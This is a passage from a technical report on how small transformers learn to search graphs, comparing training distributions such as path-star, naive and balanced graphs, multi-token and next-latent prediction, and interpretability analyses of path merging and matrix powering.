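Ranking future vertices is one of several methods that make a network predict more than the next token. *Multi-token prediction*, which some large language models use, adds extra outputs to the network so that it predicts the next several tokens at once. After training, the network writes its answers using only the ordinary next-token output.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers on path-star graphs with two arms of five vertices. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% for every amount of data they tried. Training a network of 16 million parameters (adjustable weights) to predict one additional token gave 100% accuracy with half a million training graphs.

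They also trained networks on small binary trees, where every vertex between the start and the goal has two outgoing edges. The previous vertex therefore doesn't determine the next one, so the cheat is unavailable. Unlike on the star graphs, next-token training improved with more data and larger networks. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially when data or network size was limited, so its advantage can't come only from blocking the cheat.

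Their explanation uses a transformer with two layers and a graph with two arms of three vertices. In one of their examples the edges are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, the goal is 0 and the start is 3, so the network reads the sequence 3, 7, 6, 0, 7, 2, 3, 6, 0, 3. The correct next vertex is 6, and two attention steps are enough to find it:

1. In the first layer, each position copies the token just before it. The last position, which holds the start, thereby picks up the goal, 0. The position of 0 in the edge 6→0 picks up 6.
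2. In the second layer, the last position looks for the goal among the edges, finds the 0 in 6→0, and reads off the 6 stored there.

Next-token training has trouble finding the first step. At the beginning of training, the second layer has learned nothing and averages over all positions. The correct answer, 6, occurs among the edges, but the token just before the last position is always the goal. Huang, Zhou and colleagues prove that training therefore pushes the first layer away from copying the previous token. With multi-token prediction, an extra output reads the first layer directly and has to predict the vertex after next. Here that vertex is the goal, which the first layer can supply by copying the previous token at the last position. Once the first layer does that, the second layer only has to learn a simple matching problem.

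The proof holds some weights fixed and trains the layers one after the other, which ordinary training does not do. It also relies on very short arms, where the vertex after next is already in the input. Still, similar attention patterns appeared in a standard eight-layer transformer trained on five arms of five vertices.

In *next-latent prediction*, the network learns to predict its own internal state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a small additional network alongside the transformer. It takes the numbers that the transformer's last layer produces at one position, together with the next token, and predicts the numbers at the next position. It can repeat this to predict several positions ahead. Because the small network has no access to the list of edges, the transformer has to store information about later steps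 in the numbers at earlier positions. Looking up a single edge at each step would not provide that information.

Teoh and colleagues kept Bachmann and Nagarajan's conditions, with 200,000 fixed graphs, 100 vertex numbers and each network trained on a single graph size. Next-latent prediction solved close to 100% of new problems with two arms of ten vertices, five arms of five and seven arms of seven. No other method in the comparison, including multi-token prediction, solved all three sizes. The Belief State Transformer, which adds a second transformer that reads backwards from the end, solved two of them but began to fail with seven arms. Its designers had reported better results, but with fresh graphs throughout training and only 50 vertex numbers. The data had the same effect in Frydenlund's experiments with random goals, which worked in 16 of 20 runs on arms of five vertices but in only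 3 of 20 under conditions close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's.

It is less certain whether this matters for ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured, but did not test, that a model trained on novels would learn to write a resolution that fits the preceding backstory, but not to plan the backstory. Frydenlund doubts this because such minor changes make the path-star task learnable. When Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on web text, next-latent prediction raised average accuracy on standard multiple-choice benchmarks only from 58.8% to 59.2%. Those benchmarks hardly test planning, so the small gain doesn't settle the question.

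### The graphs, the supervision or the fixed size?

On the smallest graphs, we can't determine how much each factor contributes to the failure, because changing any one of several is enough to fix it. With arms of five vertices, a decoder learns the task if the edges are in order, if training masks parts of the answer, if the targets include later vertices, or if the lengths vary. The changes differ more in how well they work on larger graphs. With three arms of nine vertices, ranking future vertices worked in all five of Frydenlund's runs, masking in four, mixed lengths in one, and ordered edges and split trees in none.

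This points to supervision as the largest factor. Next-latent prediction is further evidence, since it succeeded with the original graphs, the original small data set and a fixed size, and changed only what the network had to predict. The graphs matter mainly because they make ordinary supervision so uninformative. A path-star graph forks only once, so only one token in each answer can teach the network to search, and the scrambled edges make that token harder for a decoder to learn. On binary trees, later tokens also help teach search, and next-token training makes progress.

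If the later tokens of an answer can't supply easier searches to learn from, shorter problems could, but a generator that produces only one size leaves them out. Bachmann and Nagarajan fixed the size deliberately so that the failure couldn't be blamed on unfamiliar lengths, but this also removed a source of help. Saparov and colleagues had more success with decoders on similar-looking graphs, and Frydenlund suggests this is because their graphs varied in both shape and lookahead.

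## Balanced graphs that make shortcuts useless

Saparov and colleagues asked whether a small transformer would learn to search if its training data offered no easier way to succeed. They wrote three programs that generate path-finding problems, trained a network on each program's output, and tested every network on all three kinds of graph. Two of the programs are simple, and the third produces the balanced distribution, in which every lookahead is equally common and known shortcuts are supposed to be useless. Only networks trained on balanced graphs also did well on the other two kinds. But balanced graphs differ from the others in more than one way, and judging by the scores, the supply of long searches seems to have mattered more than the removal of shortcuts.

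All the graphs are directed and have no cycles. The network outputs only the next vertex, so its training input never includes part of the answer. This rules out the cue that spoils ordinary training on path-star graphs.

### The two simple generators

The naive generator places up to 41 vertices in a row and gives each one parents, meaning vertices with an edge leading to it. A vertex gets one parent with probability 5/8, and two, three or four with probability 1/8 each. The generator picks the parents at random from the vertices earlier in the row. It then picks a random start and goal, and tries again if no path joins them.

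These graphs rarely need a long search. Suppose every vertex had a single parent. The parent is equally likely to be any earlier vertex, so each jump to a parent goes, on average, about halfway back to the beginning of the row, and a few jumps reach the beginning. From the 41st vertex, the expected number of jumps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/40, or about 4.3. The path from start to goal is usually even shorter, because the two are seldom at opposite ends of the row and additional parents often provide a shorter route. A long lookahead also requires a second long path that leaves the same start and stays separate from the first.

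Saparov and colleagues sampled 10 million naive graphs with 41 vertices each. The lookahead was typically 1 or 2, and larger values became exponentially rarer, with anything above 6 described as "astronomically unlikely". The training problems were probably even easier. The network's 128-token input has room for only 41 edges, and vertices in naive graphs have 1.75 parents on average, so the generator discards most graphs with more than about 25 vertices because they don't fit. Filtering its output for long lookaheads would be impractical for the same reason that filtering SimpleLogic problems took so much computation.

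The star generator produces path-star graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan fixed the number and length of the arms for each network, but here both vary between problems. Long lookaheads are common, but the graphs are very regular, since every vertex except the start has exactly one parent.

### Building a balanced graph

The balanced generator first samples a lookahead, then builds a graph with that lookahead. Suppose it samples a lookahead of 10 and the graph can have at most 41 vertices.

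1. It makes a chain of 10 edges, 1→2→…→11. Vertex 1 is the start and vertex 11 is the goal.
2. It chooses how many competing branches to add, say two. Three chains of 10 edges from a common start need 31 vertices, and the generator allows up to six more at random, say five, for a total of 36. Each competing branch has 10 or 11 edges, so the two might be 1→12→…→21 and 1→22→…→32.
3. It adds a chain that leads into the start, here 33→34→1.
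4. It adds the remaining vertices, 35 and 36, one at a time. Each gets up to three children and up to three parents among the vertices already there. Vertex 35 might get the edges 5→35, 35→16 and 35→27. Vertex 36 might get 5→36, 24→36, 33→36 and 36→16.
5. It renumbers all the vertices at random, and the edges go into the input in random order.

The second step defeats rules based on branch length. If the wrong branches were shorter, a network could rule them out as soon as they ended, or follow the longest branch. An 11-edge branch can't be the right one in this example, but finding that out takes at least as much searching as finding the goal.

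After the second step, the start, vertex 1, is the only vertex without a parent. A network could therefore follow the edges back from the goal until they ran out and output the second-to-last vertex it reached, without checking which vertex was the start. The incoming chain gives the start a parent, so this rule outputs 34, which is wrong.

Until the fourth step, no vertex has more than one parent, so only one path leads back from the goal. After the extra vertices are added, vertex 16 has three parents and vertex 5 has three children. The generator is more likely to connect new vertices to those that already have many edges of the relevant kind, so a few end up with high degree. Saparov and colleagues did this to stop the network from exploiting the low degree that every vertex would otherwise have. The last step removes any information about the graph's shape that the vertex numbers or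 the order of the edges might give.

The graphs have less room for these precautions than the description suggests. At most six vertices are left over after the chains, however large the graph. With a lookahead of 20, two branches use all 41 vertices, leaving none for an incoming chain or extra vertices, so the "balanced" graph is a path-star with two arms. The fourth step can also undo part of the first two. If a new vertex had the start as a parent and the goal as a child, the goal would be only two steps away, and the published procedure has no check against this. Saparov and colleagues also did not measure how often simple rules, such as moving to the neighbour with the most edges, succeed on the finished graphs. They base their argument that shortcuts are useless on the design and on how the trained networks perform.

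### Four networks, three kinds of graph

The networks followed the design of GPT-2, an early language model, with a few changes. Each had six layers, one attention head per layer and a hidden dimension of 16. The full width must be larger, because the network also marks each of the 128 positions with a separate number. The networks had no causal mask, the restriction that keeps a decoder from using later tokens.

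Each network started from random weights and trained on 883 million examples. The generator produced new examples throughout training, and the researchers removed any that also appeared in the test set, so the networks had little opportunity to memorize. If several paths led to the goal, training treated one at random as correct, while the test accepted a step along any of them. A fourth network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads only up to 12.

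The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows what a network would score by picking one of the start's branches at random, assuming that every possible number of branches is equally common.

| Tested on | Trained on naive | Trained on star | Trained on balanced, up to 20 | Trained on balanced, up to 12 | Random branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
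| Naive graphs | 99 | 65 | 99 | 99 | – |
| Star graphs | 81 | 100 | 100 | 98 | – |
| Balanced, lookahead 3 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Balanced, lookahead 4 | 93 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 21 |
| Balanced, lookahead 5 | 26 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Balanced, lookahead 10 | 33 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 36 |
| Balanced, lookahead 12 | 40 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 42 |
| Balanced, lookahead 13 | 43 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 42 |
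| Balanced, lookahead 14 | 51 | 99 | 99 | 96 | 50 |
| Balanced, lookahead 15 | 52 | 99 | 99 | 84 | 50 |
| Balanced, lookahead 16 | 50 | 99 | 99 | 67 | 50 |
| Balanced, lookahead 17 | 52 | 98 | 98 | 53 | 50 |
| Balanced, lookahead 20 | 49 | 100 | 97 | 49 | 50 |

The naive network was almost perfect up to a lookahead of 3, but its accuracy fell sharply between 4 and 5. From 5 onward, it stayed within about three percentage points of random choice. Accuracy then rose from 26% to around 50% because fewer branches fit in the graph as they get longer, which makes a random choice more likely to be correct. The training data included problems with a lookahead of 5, but apparently not often enough for the network to learn to solve them.

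The star network did surprisingly well on balanced graphs, with at least 92% at every lookahead, but scored only 65% on naive ones. The network trained on the full balanced distribution scored at least 96% on everything.

The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 generalized to lookaheads of 13 and 14. Saparov and colleagues say that it did not generalize further, but its accuracy fell gradually, to 84% at 15 and 67% at 16, both well above chance. From 17 onwards it performed at chance.

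Frydenlund notes that these figures come from the best model rather than an average over training runs, so they show what balanced training can achieve rather than its usual result. In a separate experiment by Saparov and colleagues, with shorter training, fewer than one run in five learned the balanced distribution once graphs had more than 40 vertices. Differences of a few points between columns therefore mean little, but an unlucky run is a much less likely explanation for the naive network's collapse or the star network's 65%.

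### The same problems as sentences

Saparov and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with proofs, writing each edge as a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". The network again started from random weights, with every word and punctuation mark as a token, so it had to learn the sentence pattern as well as the search. Each edge took up 12 tokens instead of three.

They trained on balanced problems whose maximum size ranged from 6 to 30 vertices, with five random seeds for each size. They report that training went very similarly to the symbolic version, and that larger graphs were harder to learn, especially when measured by computation.

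This supports a narrower claim than the table does. The researchers trained the sentence networks only on balanced data, so there is no comparison with naive or star training. They also report loss instead of accuracy. Loss is higher when the network gives less probability to the right answer. On naive test problems, the sentence networks' loss stayed above 0.1, while the best symbolic networks reached about 0.001. The sentence networks could learn the balanced problems, at least for smaller graphs, but it isn't clear that the skill carried over to naive problems as completely as it did for the symbolic networks.

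### More long searches or fewer shortcuts?

Unlike the naive generator, the balanced one makes long lookaheads common and breaks the cues that shortcuts rely on. Saparov and colleagues designed it to do both. Their conclusion that a transformer can learn to search "when given the right training distribution" doesn't depend on which change matters more, but anyone designing training data for another task needs to know which one does.

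The naive network shows little sign of having learned a shortcut. If it had relied on a cue that balanced graphs break, it should have failed on them at a lookahead of 2 as well as at 12, but it scored 99% or 100% at lookaheads of 1, 2 and 3, where the extra vertices make up a larger share of small graphs. Unfamiliar size doesn't explain the collapse at longer lookaheads either, since a balanced graph with a lookahead of 3 can have 13 branches and 40 vertices, far more than most naive graphs that fit in the input. The simplest explanation is that the network searched only about four steps ahead because its training data seldom required more. Saparov and colleagues also blame the shortage of long-lookahead examples. By contrast, the network trained on the undirected random graphs of Ye and colleagues learned to compare degrees and failed on two cliques, where no long search was needed.

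The clearest comparison is between the two balanced networks, whose training graphs came from the same procedure, with the same precautions against shortcuts, and differed only in their range of lookaheads. At a lookahead of 17, the network trained on longer lookaheads scored 98% and the other scored 53%. Precautions against shortcuts are therefore not enough if the training data lacks long searches. The star network trained on long lookaheads without incoming chains or extra vertices, yet it came close to the stronger balanced network on balanced graphs. This is hardly surprising at the longest lookaheads, where balanced graphs are nearly or exactly stars.

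The evidence that breaking cues matters comes almost entirely from one comparison on naive graphs, where the star network scored 65% and the balanced network scored 99%. This gap has two possible explanations. In a star, a network can work back from the goal without meeting a fork, while three-eighths of the vertices in a naive graph are meant to have several parents. The star network may have learned a shortcut that relies on there being only one parent, or it may have learned a real search that had never had to follow two parents at once. The extra vertices in balanced graphs would help in either case, because they make the cue unreliable and give the network practice with forks. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but the distinction may not matter much to someone designing training data, since one way to make a cue useless is to include graphs on which it fails.

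Frydenlund offers a third explanation, that balanced graphs have a range of lookaheads and so supply the easier searches that fixed-size path-star graphs lack. He suggests that "Shortcuts are probably the symptom, not the illness". This fits the results with the star generator, which also varies the length of its arms. But the comparison with his own failures on fixed-size stars is loose. As Frydenlund acknowledges, most of Saparov and colleagues' networks had no causal mask, and they also used a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and nearly nine times as many examples.

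Saparov and colleagues set a maximum lookahead but never a minimum, so a useful experiment would be to train a network only on balanced graphs with lookaheads from 10 to 20. This would remove the easy searches without making shortcuts any more useful. If the network still learned to search, that would count against Frydenlund's explanation, while failure would support it. A second experiment would keep the balanced graph shapes but make long lookaheads as rare as they are in the naive generator's graphs. If that network also stopped at about four steps, the scarcity of long searches would be enough to explain the naive network's collapse.

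Later studies have changed the task as well as the data, so none is a straightforward replication. The closest is by Huang and colleagues, a group that includes Saparov. They drew lookaheads uniformly, as in the balanced distribution, but their longest problems consist only of a correct chain and a wrong chain of the same length. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained language model with about 0.6 billion parameters, on these problems written as sentences. Without a curriculum, it reached 98% accuracy on lookaheads up to 128 but stalled at about 45% when the range went up to 256. A uniform spread of lookaheads can therefore teach very long searches with few of the original precautions, at least to a pretrained model, but it doesn't guarantee success. The tests used the same kind of two-chain problem as the training, so they don't show whether the model would handle forks better than the star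 network did.

A generator can remove cues much more strictly than the balanced one does. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) uses a test, based on a 2025 design by Mirtaheri and colleagues, in which the input contains a random tree of 20 vertices and an exact copy of it, with no edges between the two. The network gets a root in one tree and two corresponding vertices, one from each tree, and has to decide which of them it can reach from the root. Both have the same depth and the same numbers of incoming and outgoing edges, so comparing these features gives no better than 50% accuracy. The distance from the root to the correct vertex ranges from 3 to 16 and averages 8.3. Because the copy removes these cues at any distance, such a generator could make long searches common or rare without making the cues more useful, which the naive, star and balanced graphs can't do.

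## The path-merging procedure found inside the trained network

The networks trained on balanced graphs nearly always chose the right next vertex, but their accuracy does not show how they did it. Saparov and colleagues suspected path merging, in which each layer joins sets of reachable vertices, and built a method to look for it one input at a time. They found it on more than 90% of the inputs they gave the network trained on the full balanced distribution. However, the method also found path merging on many inputs that another network probably got wrong, so a high detection rate is weaker evidence of a working search than it seems.

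### Eight edges in four layers

In a chain of eight edges, 1→2→…→9, let 1 be the start and 9 the goal. Before the first layer, each vertex's representation (its list of numbers) describes only that vertex. In every layer, each vertex copies from the farthest vertex in its reachable set and adds everything that vertex can reach so far.

| Layer | Vertex 1 copies from | Vertex 1 then holds | Vertex 5 copies from | Vertex 5 then holds |
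|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 6 | 5 to 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 6 | 5 to 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 to 5 | 7 | 5 to 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 to 9 | nothing new | 5 to 9 |

In the fourth layer, a single copy adds four vertices to vertex 1's set, because vertex 5's set already contains them. The two sets joined in each merge cover the same distance, so the reach doubles from one step to two, four and eight.

In real inputs, a vertex appears once for every edge it belongs to, so "vertex 5" stands for several tokens. At a fork, a vertex has to take in more than one set, which attention can do by spreading its weight over several tokens. The network could also work in the opposite direction and store, for each vertex, the vertices that lead to it.

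Breadth-first and depth-first search would both need at least eight steps on this chain. Path merging builds sets for all the vertices, including those the start can't reach, without a frontier or an order of visits. It doesn't need the goal to build these sets. This takes more total work but fewer rounds. The search is exhaustive in that it follows every branch within its reach, rather than selecting those that look promising.

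There are also proofs that a few layers can follow a long chain. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers can follow *k* references, one after another, through a sequence, so eight references need at most five layers. If a conjecture the paper relies on is true, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log *k* unless the layers become much wider. Ma and Sojoudi's construction uses layers that double the reach, and Ye and colleagues prove a related result with powers of a matrix. Finding out whether a trained network does anything similar requires inspecting it.

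### Tracing a prediction back through the layers

Saparov and colleagues give a small example with the edges 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3. The start is 8 and the goal is 6, so the right answer is 3. Their method is meant to identify which tokens copied from which others to produce that answer. The six-layer network with 128 input tokens has 98,304 attention weights to consider.

1. **Find the copies that matter in the last layer.** The method changes each weight at the final token, first to zero and then to the largest weight in its row. It keeps the copy if either change lowers the score of the network's answer by more than a set threshold. The second change is needed because a token sometimes attends to every other token except one, and the exception carries the information.
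2. **Work backwards.** The method makes the same changes in the earlier layers. It keeps a copy if changing its weight noticeably alters a copy already kept in the last layer, or lowers the score of the answer.
3. **Find what each copy depends on.** The method replaces a vertex number with one that isn't in the graph, or blanks out a position, and checks whether the two tokens still match. This is a form of activation patching, which means putting values from an altered input into the network to see what changes. If the 3 in 8→3 copies from the 3 in 3→6 because the numbers match, replacing 3 should weaken the match.
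4. **Link the copies.** Starting from the input, the method accepts a copy only if both tokens already contain the information it depends on. It then drops any copy that doesn't lead to the output.

The result is a graph of copying operations for one input. The researchers kept only the operations that merged paths or copied from vertices reachable from the start or the goal. They counted an input as explained if, for every vertex on the correct path, an unbroken sequence of merges carried information from that vertex's token in the first layer to the last token in the last layer.

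### How often path merging turned up

They applied this test to 2,000 held-out inputs, made up of 100 naive graphs and 100 balanced graphs for each lookahead from 1 to 19. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of inputs explained by path merging, and the second is the percentage answered correctly in the earlier accuracy test. The last column gives only the percentage explained.

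| Tested on | Trained on naive | Trained on balanced, up to 20 | Trained on balanced, up to 12 | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive graphs | 99 / 99 | 97 / 99 | 100 / 99 | 5 |
| Balanced, lookahead 1 | 100 / 99 | 99 / 100 | 76 / 100 | 5 |
| Balanced, lookahead 3 | 99 / 99 | 94 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 0 |
| Balanced, lookahead 5 | 88 / 26 | 98 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 0 |
| Balanced, lookahead 8 | 79 / 31 | 96 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 0 |
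| Balanced, lookahead 12 | 59 / 40 | 97 / 99 | 99 / 100 | 0 |
| Balanced, lookahead 15 | 43 / 52 | 93 / 99 | 95 / 84 | 0 |
| Balanced, lookahead 17 | 55 / 52 | 94 / 98 | 87 / 53 | 0 |
| Balanced, lookahead 19 | 67 / 52 | 92 / 98 | 84 / 50 | 0 |

Path merging explained 92% to 99% of inputs at every lookahead in the network trained on the full balanced distribution. The untrained network almost never met the criterion, so training must have produced the merges.

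The naive network is harder to interpret. At a lookahead of 5, it answered only 26% of inputs correctly, yet 88% met the criterion for being explained by path merging. So at least about 60% of inputs met the criterion even though the network got them wrong. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 shows the same pattern at lookaheads of 17 and 19, where it did no better than chance.

The network can meet the criterion even when it answers incorrectly, because the criterion only requires that information about the correct path reach the last token. Information about the wrong branches may reach it too, and the network may be unable to identify which first move leads to the goal. Frydenlund's networks had similar difficulty matching the first and last vertices of each arm.

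For the balanced networks, the high percentages are more convincing within the trained range, where accuracy is also high. But even in that range, path merging explained only 76% of the inputs on balanced graphs with a lookahead of 1, although the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 got every answer right. The method may have missed some merges, or the network may have another way to solve these very easy problems.

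The analysis discards operations that don't fit path merging, so it can't rule out that the network also uses other heuristics. The published comparison also leaves out the star network. Inspecting that network might have shown why it did poorly on naive graphs.

### Merges that fall short

The researchers call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. Many merges weren't maximal, and on the chain of eight edges, a single non-maximal merge is enough to miss the goal. Suppose that in the third layer, vertex 1 copies from vertex 2 instead of vertex 3. It then holds 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 5. In the fourth layer it copies from vertex 4, which holds 4 to 8, so it ends up with 1 to 8 and misses the goal, vertex 9, even though every other merge was maximal.

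In the network trained on the full balanced distribution, between 69% and 86% of merges were maximal, depending on the type of graph and the lookahead. The range was 65% to 80% for the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, and 15% to 63% for the naive network.

Six layers of maximal merges would reach 32 steps, but the training problems never needed more than 20, or 12 for the more restricted network. Training therefore did little to favor maximal merges. On problems that need at most 12 steps, a network that reaches 12 through a mixture of large and small merges gets the same training score as one that could reach 32. Saparov and colleagues say this explains why the network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 steps failed at longer ones.

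The explanation is plausible, but the averages don't establish it.

At a lookahead of 17, 84% of merges were maximal in the network that succeeded and 80% in the one that failed, a small gap compared with the difference in accuracy. An average over all merges can hide a single short merge that keeps the network from reaching the goal. Measuring how far the set at the last token reaches on each input would be a more direct test. The gradual fall in accuracy beyond a lookahead of 14 fits the explanation, since short merges would set the search back more steps on some graphs than on others.

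### Backward chaining in a network trained on trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a different procedure in a network trained on trees. They generated random binary trees with 16 vertices, chose a leaf (a vertex with no outgoing edges) as the goal, and trained a decoder to write the whole path from the root to the goal. The network had 1.2 million parameters and six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees with shuffled edges, it wrote 99.7% of paths correctly on 15,000 new trees.

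The network mostly works backwards from the goal. In the first layer, the end vertex of each edge copies the edge's start vertex, and the final position copies the goal. In each later layer, the final position finds the edge that enters the vertex it has reached and copies that edge's start vertex. If the path is 1→2→…→9, the final position holds 9 after the first layer, then 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Six layers can therefore follow at most five edges, whereas path merging could cover all eight in four layers.

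To test this account, the researchers swapped the output of an attention head with its output on another tree. They chose trees that had the same vertex at the point the head was supposed to have reached, so the swap should have made no difference if the account was correct. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept nearly all its performance. On longer paths, the first four layers still behaved as expected, but swapping the outputs of the last two layers led to confident wrong answers. This test measures whether the proposed procedure accounts for the network's performance, which is stricter than checking whether the right information arrives.

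Two other mechanisms help with longer paths. The network also chains backwards from other vertices and stores the resulting pieces of path at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. It can then join a piece to the chain from the goal. When the researchers replaced the contents of these tokens with values from another tree, predictions barely changed for paths of up to five edges but got much worse for longer ones. Brinkmann and colleagues also call this "path merging", but it differs from the repeated doubling that Saparov and colleagues describe because each piece grows by one edge per layer before the network joins it to another.

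The other mechanism is a shortcut that favours moves to vertices that aren't leaves. For every edge except those leaving the current vertex, the last two layers lower the score of the vertex the edge enters and raise the score of the vertex it leaves. For example, if the current vertex is 1, its children are 2 and 6, and the other edges are 2→3 and 3→4, then 2→3 raises the score of vertex 2, while vertex 6 gets no increase because it is a leaf. For vertex 3, the decrease from 2→3 and the increase from 3→4 roughly cancel. The network therefore favours 2 without computing whether it leads to the goal.

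### What the training graphs explain

The leaf shortcut is the clearest effect of the training graphs. With only 16 vertices in a tree, a long path leaves few vertices for the side branches, so a wrong move often leads straight to a leaf. In a balanced graph, every competing branch is at least as long as the correct one, so the first vertex on a wrong branch is not a leaf unless the lookahead is 1, and the shortcut is of little use.

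Trees also make it easy to work backwards, because every vertex except the root has one parent, so the network only has to track one vertex at a time. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) makes a similar distinction for transformers that write out their steps. They can go from the goal to the root in a simple chain, but writing the path from the root to the goal takes two stages.

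But networks can also learn backward chaining when vertices have more than one parent. *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and more exploratory study, trained one network on trees and another on graphs in which every vertex could reach every other. In both networks, the early layers copied the goal and then moved back from it one edge at a time. Only the second network also had attention patterns that followed edges forward. It had four attention heads per layer instead of one, though, so the graphs may not be the only reason for the difference.

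Search length probably matters more for doubling. A six-layer network can't follow 20 edges one at a time, so plain backward chaining can't solve the longest balanced problems. The tree network could solve many of its problems by chaining and handle the rest with stored pieces and the leaf shortcut.

The causal mask may also contribute to the difference. In the tree network that Sheshadri and colleagues studied, edges also collected information from other edges, sometimes several steps back, which is closer to path merging. The mask allows this only when the needed edge comes earlier in the input, and the behaviour disappeared when the edges were listed from the leaves to the root. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs in leaf-to-root order, so their results may make the procedure look more like pure backward chaining than it would on shuffled edges. Saparov and colleagues' network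 had no causal mask, so any edge could copy from any other. Training the same unmasked network on trees and on balanced graphs would separate the effect of the data from that of the mask.

### Later work and larger networks

*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) reports that decoders solving path problems gather edges over several layers, mostly early ones. On denser graphs, the gathering tends to happen in later layers. This resembles path merging, but it doesn't by itself show that the network builds reachable sets or that their reach doubles.

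Saparov and colleagues' method would be hard to use on much larger networks because the number of forward passes it requires grows with the number of layers, the number of features tested, and the square of the input length. Their network was also unusually easy to inspect, with one attention head per layer and separate numbers for each vertex and position.

Accuracy can still rule out some procedures in larger networks. Huang and colleagues trained a pretrained model, Qwen3-0.6B, to 98% accuracy on lookaheads up to 128. The model has only 28 layers, so it can't be solving the longest of those problems by following one edge per layer from a single position. It could be using repeated doubling, which would need only eight layers, or building many shorter pieces in parallel and joining them later, as the tree network does. Its accuracy doesn't show which method it uses.

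## Keeping training graphs within the network's reach

A search that doubles its reach at every layer can still cover only a limited distance. If the training graphs contain longer distances, no search the network could learn will answer every question correctly. In a paper released in October 2025 and revised in February 2026, Ye and colleagues argue that graphs beyond a network's reach push training towards a shortcut, and that removing them lets the same network learn to search. Their experiments support this remedy for networks with one or two layers. Their proofs cover a simplified transformer and assume a condition that the training data may not meet.

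### A billion graphs and still a shortcut

The work started from the two-layer transformers that did well on random 20-vertex graphs but failed on graphs made of two separate chains or two separate cliques. Too little data is unlikely to explain the failure, since training used a billion graphs and showed each one only once. Memorization is also unlikely, because there are more than 10^57 possible graphs on 20 vertices.

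These networks take an adjacency matrix as input rather than a list of edges. The matrix is a table with one row and one column for each vertex. It has a 1 where two vertices share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, except that Ye and colleagues also put a 1 everywhere on the diagonal, as if each vertex had an edge to itself. Each row is one token, so every token starts with a complete list of one vertex's neighbours. The network returns a table of the same size, in which the score for each pair of vertices should be positive exactly when a path joins them.

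### A transformer that keeps every intermediate result

An ordinary transformer layer adds its result to the numbers a token already holds, which makes the two hard to separate later. Ye and colleagues therefore analysed a *disentangled transformer*, in which each layer appends its result as new numbers instead. The drawback is that each token's list of numbers doubles in length at every layer.

Write *A* for the adjacency matrix, *I* for the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and *n* for the number of vertices. The network starts with the table *H* = [*I*, *A*], so each vertex holds its own label followed by its list of neighbours. A layer with weight matrix *W* then appends

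(1/*n*) · ReLU(*H W H*ᵀ) · *H*

The product *H W H*ᵀ gives an attention weight for every pair of vertices, and ReLU replaces negative weights with zero. Multiplying these weights by *H* gives each vertex a weighted sum of the other vertices' lists. After the last layer, the network cuts the long table into *n*-by-*n* blocks and adds them up to get the scores. The network learns only the matrices *W*.

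### Why each layer triples the reach

When *W* is the identity matrix, the attention weight between two vertices measures how much their lists overlap. If every list covers the vertices up to *r* steps away, two lists overlap whenever their vertices are at most 2*r* steps apart. The layer copies the other vertex's list, which extends another *r* steps, so the new list reaches 3*r* steps. The lists start with a reach of one step, so they reach 3 steps after one layer, 9 after two and 27 after three. The path merging that Saparov and colleagues describe only doubles the reach, because each vertex there copies from a vertex already in its own set.

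The same calculation works with powers of the adjacency matrix. The entry of *A*^*k* for two vertices counts the *k*-step walks between them. Because *A* has ones on its diagonal, a walk may stay in place for a step, so the entry is positive exactly when the vertices are at most *k* steps apart. One layer computes *H H*ᵀ = *I* + *A*² and multiplies this by *H* to get [*I* + *A*², *A* + *A*³]. This raises the highest power to 3, and a second layer raises it to 9. Ye and colleagues call this procedure matrix powering. It is a search in this report's sense, because a positive score always comes from an actual path.

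The one-layer case is small enough to work out by hand. On a chain of five vertices, 1–2–3–4–5, these are the entries for vertex 1:

| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *A*² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *A*³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Final score | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The network correctly connects vertex 1 to vertices 2, 3 and 4 but misses vertex 5, which is four steps away. If vertex 5 is removed, the powers in the other columns stay the same and the last score becomes 0.25, so the network solves the chain of four completely. Vertices in a different chain would get a score of zero, since no power of *A* contains a walk between separate pieces of a graph.

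### The capacity theorem

The diameter of a graph is the largest shortest-path distance between any two vertices joined by a path. With every *W* set to the identity, *L* layers can solve all graphs with a diameter up to 3^*L*. Ye and colleagues also prove that every *L*-layer network with non-negative weights fails on some graph with a diameter of 3^*L* + 1. They call 3^*L* the network's capacity.

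The proof of this limit considers two kinds of network. The first sometimes gives a positive attention weight to two vertices in separate pieces of a graph. Only a limited number of vertices and edges can cause that mistake, so the proof keeps those and arranges other vertices in a chain 3^*L* + 1 edges long. The mistake remains because, without negative weights, nothing the network computes from the rest of the graph can cancel it. The second kind of network never makes this mistake. As a result, each layer can at most triple the distance information has spread, so the network fails to detect that the two ends of a chain of that length are connected.

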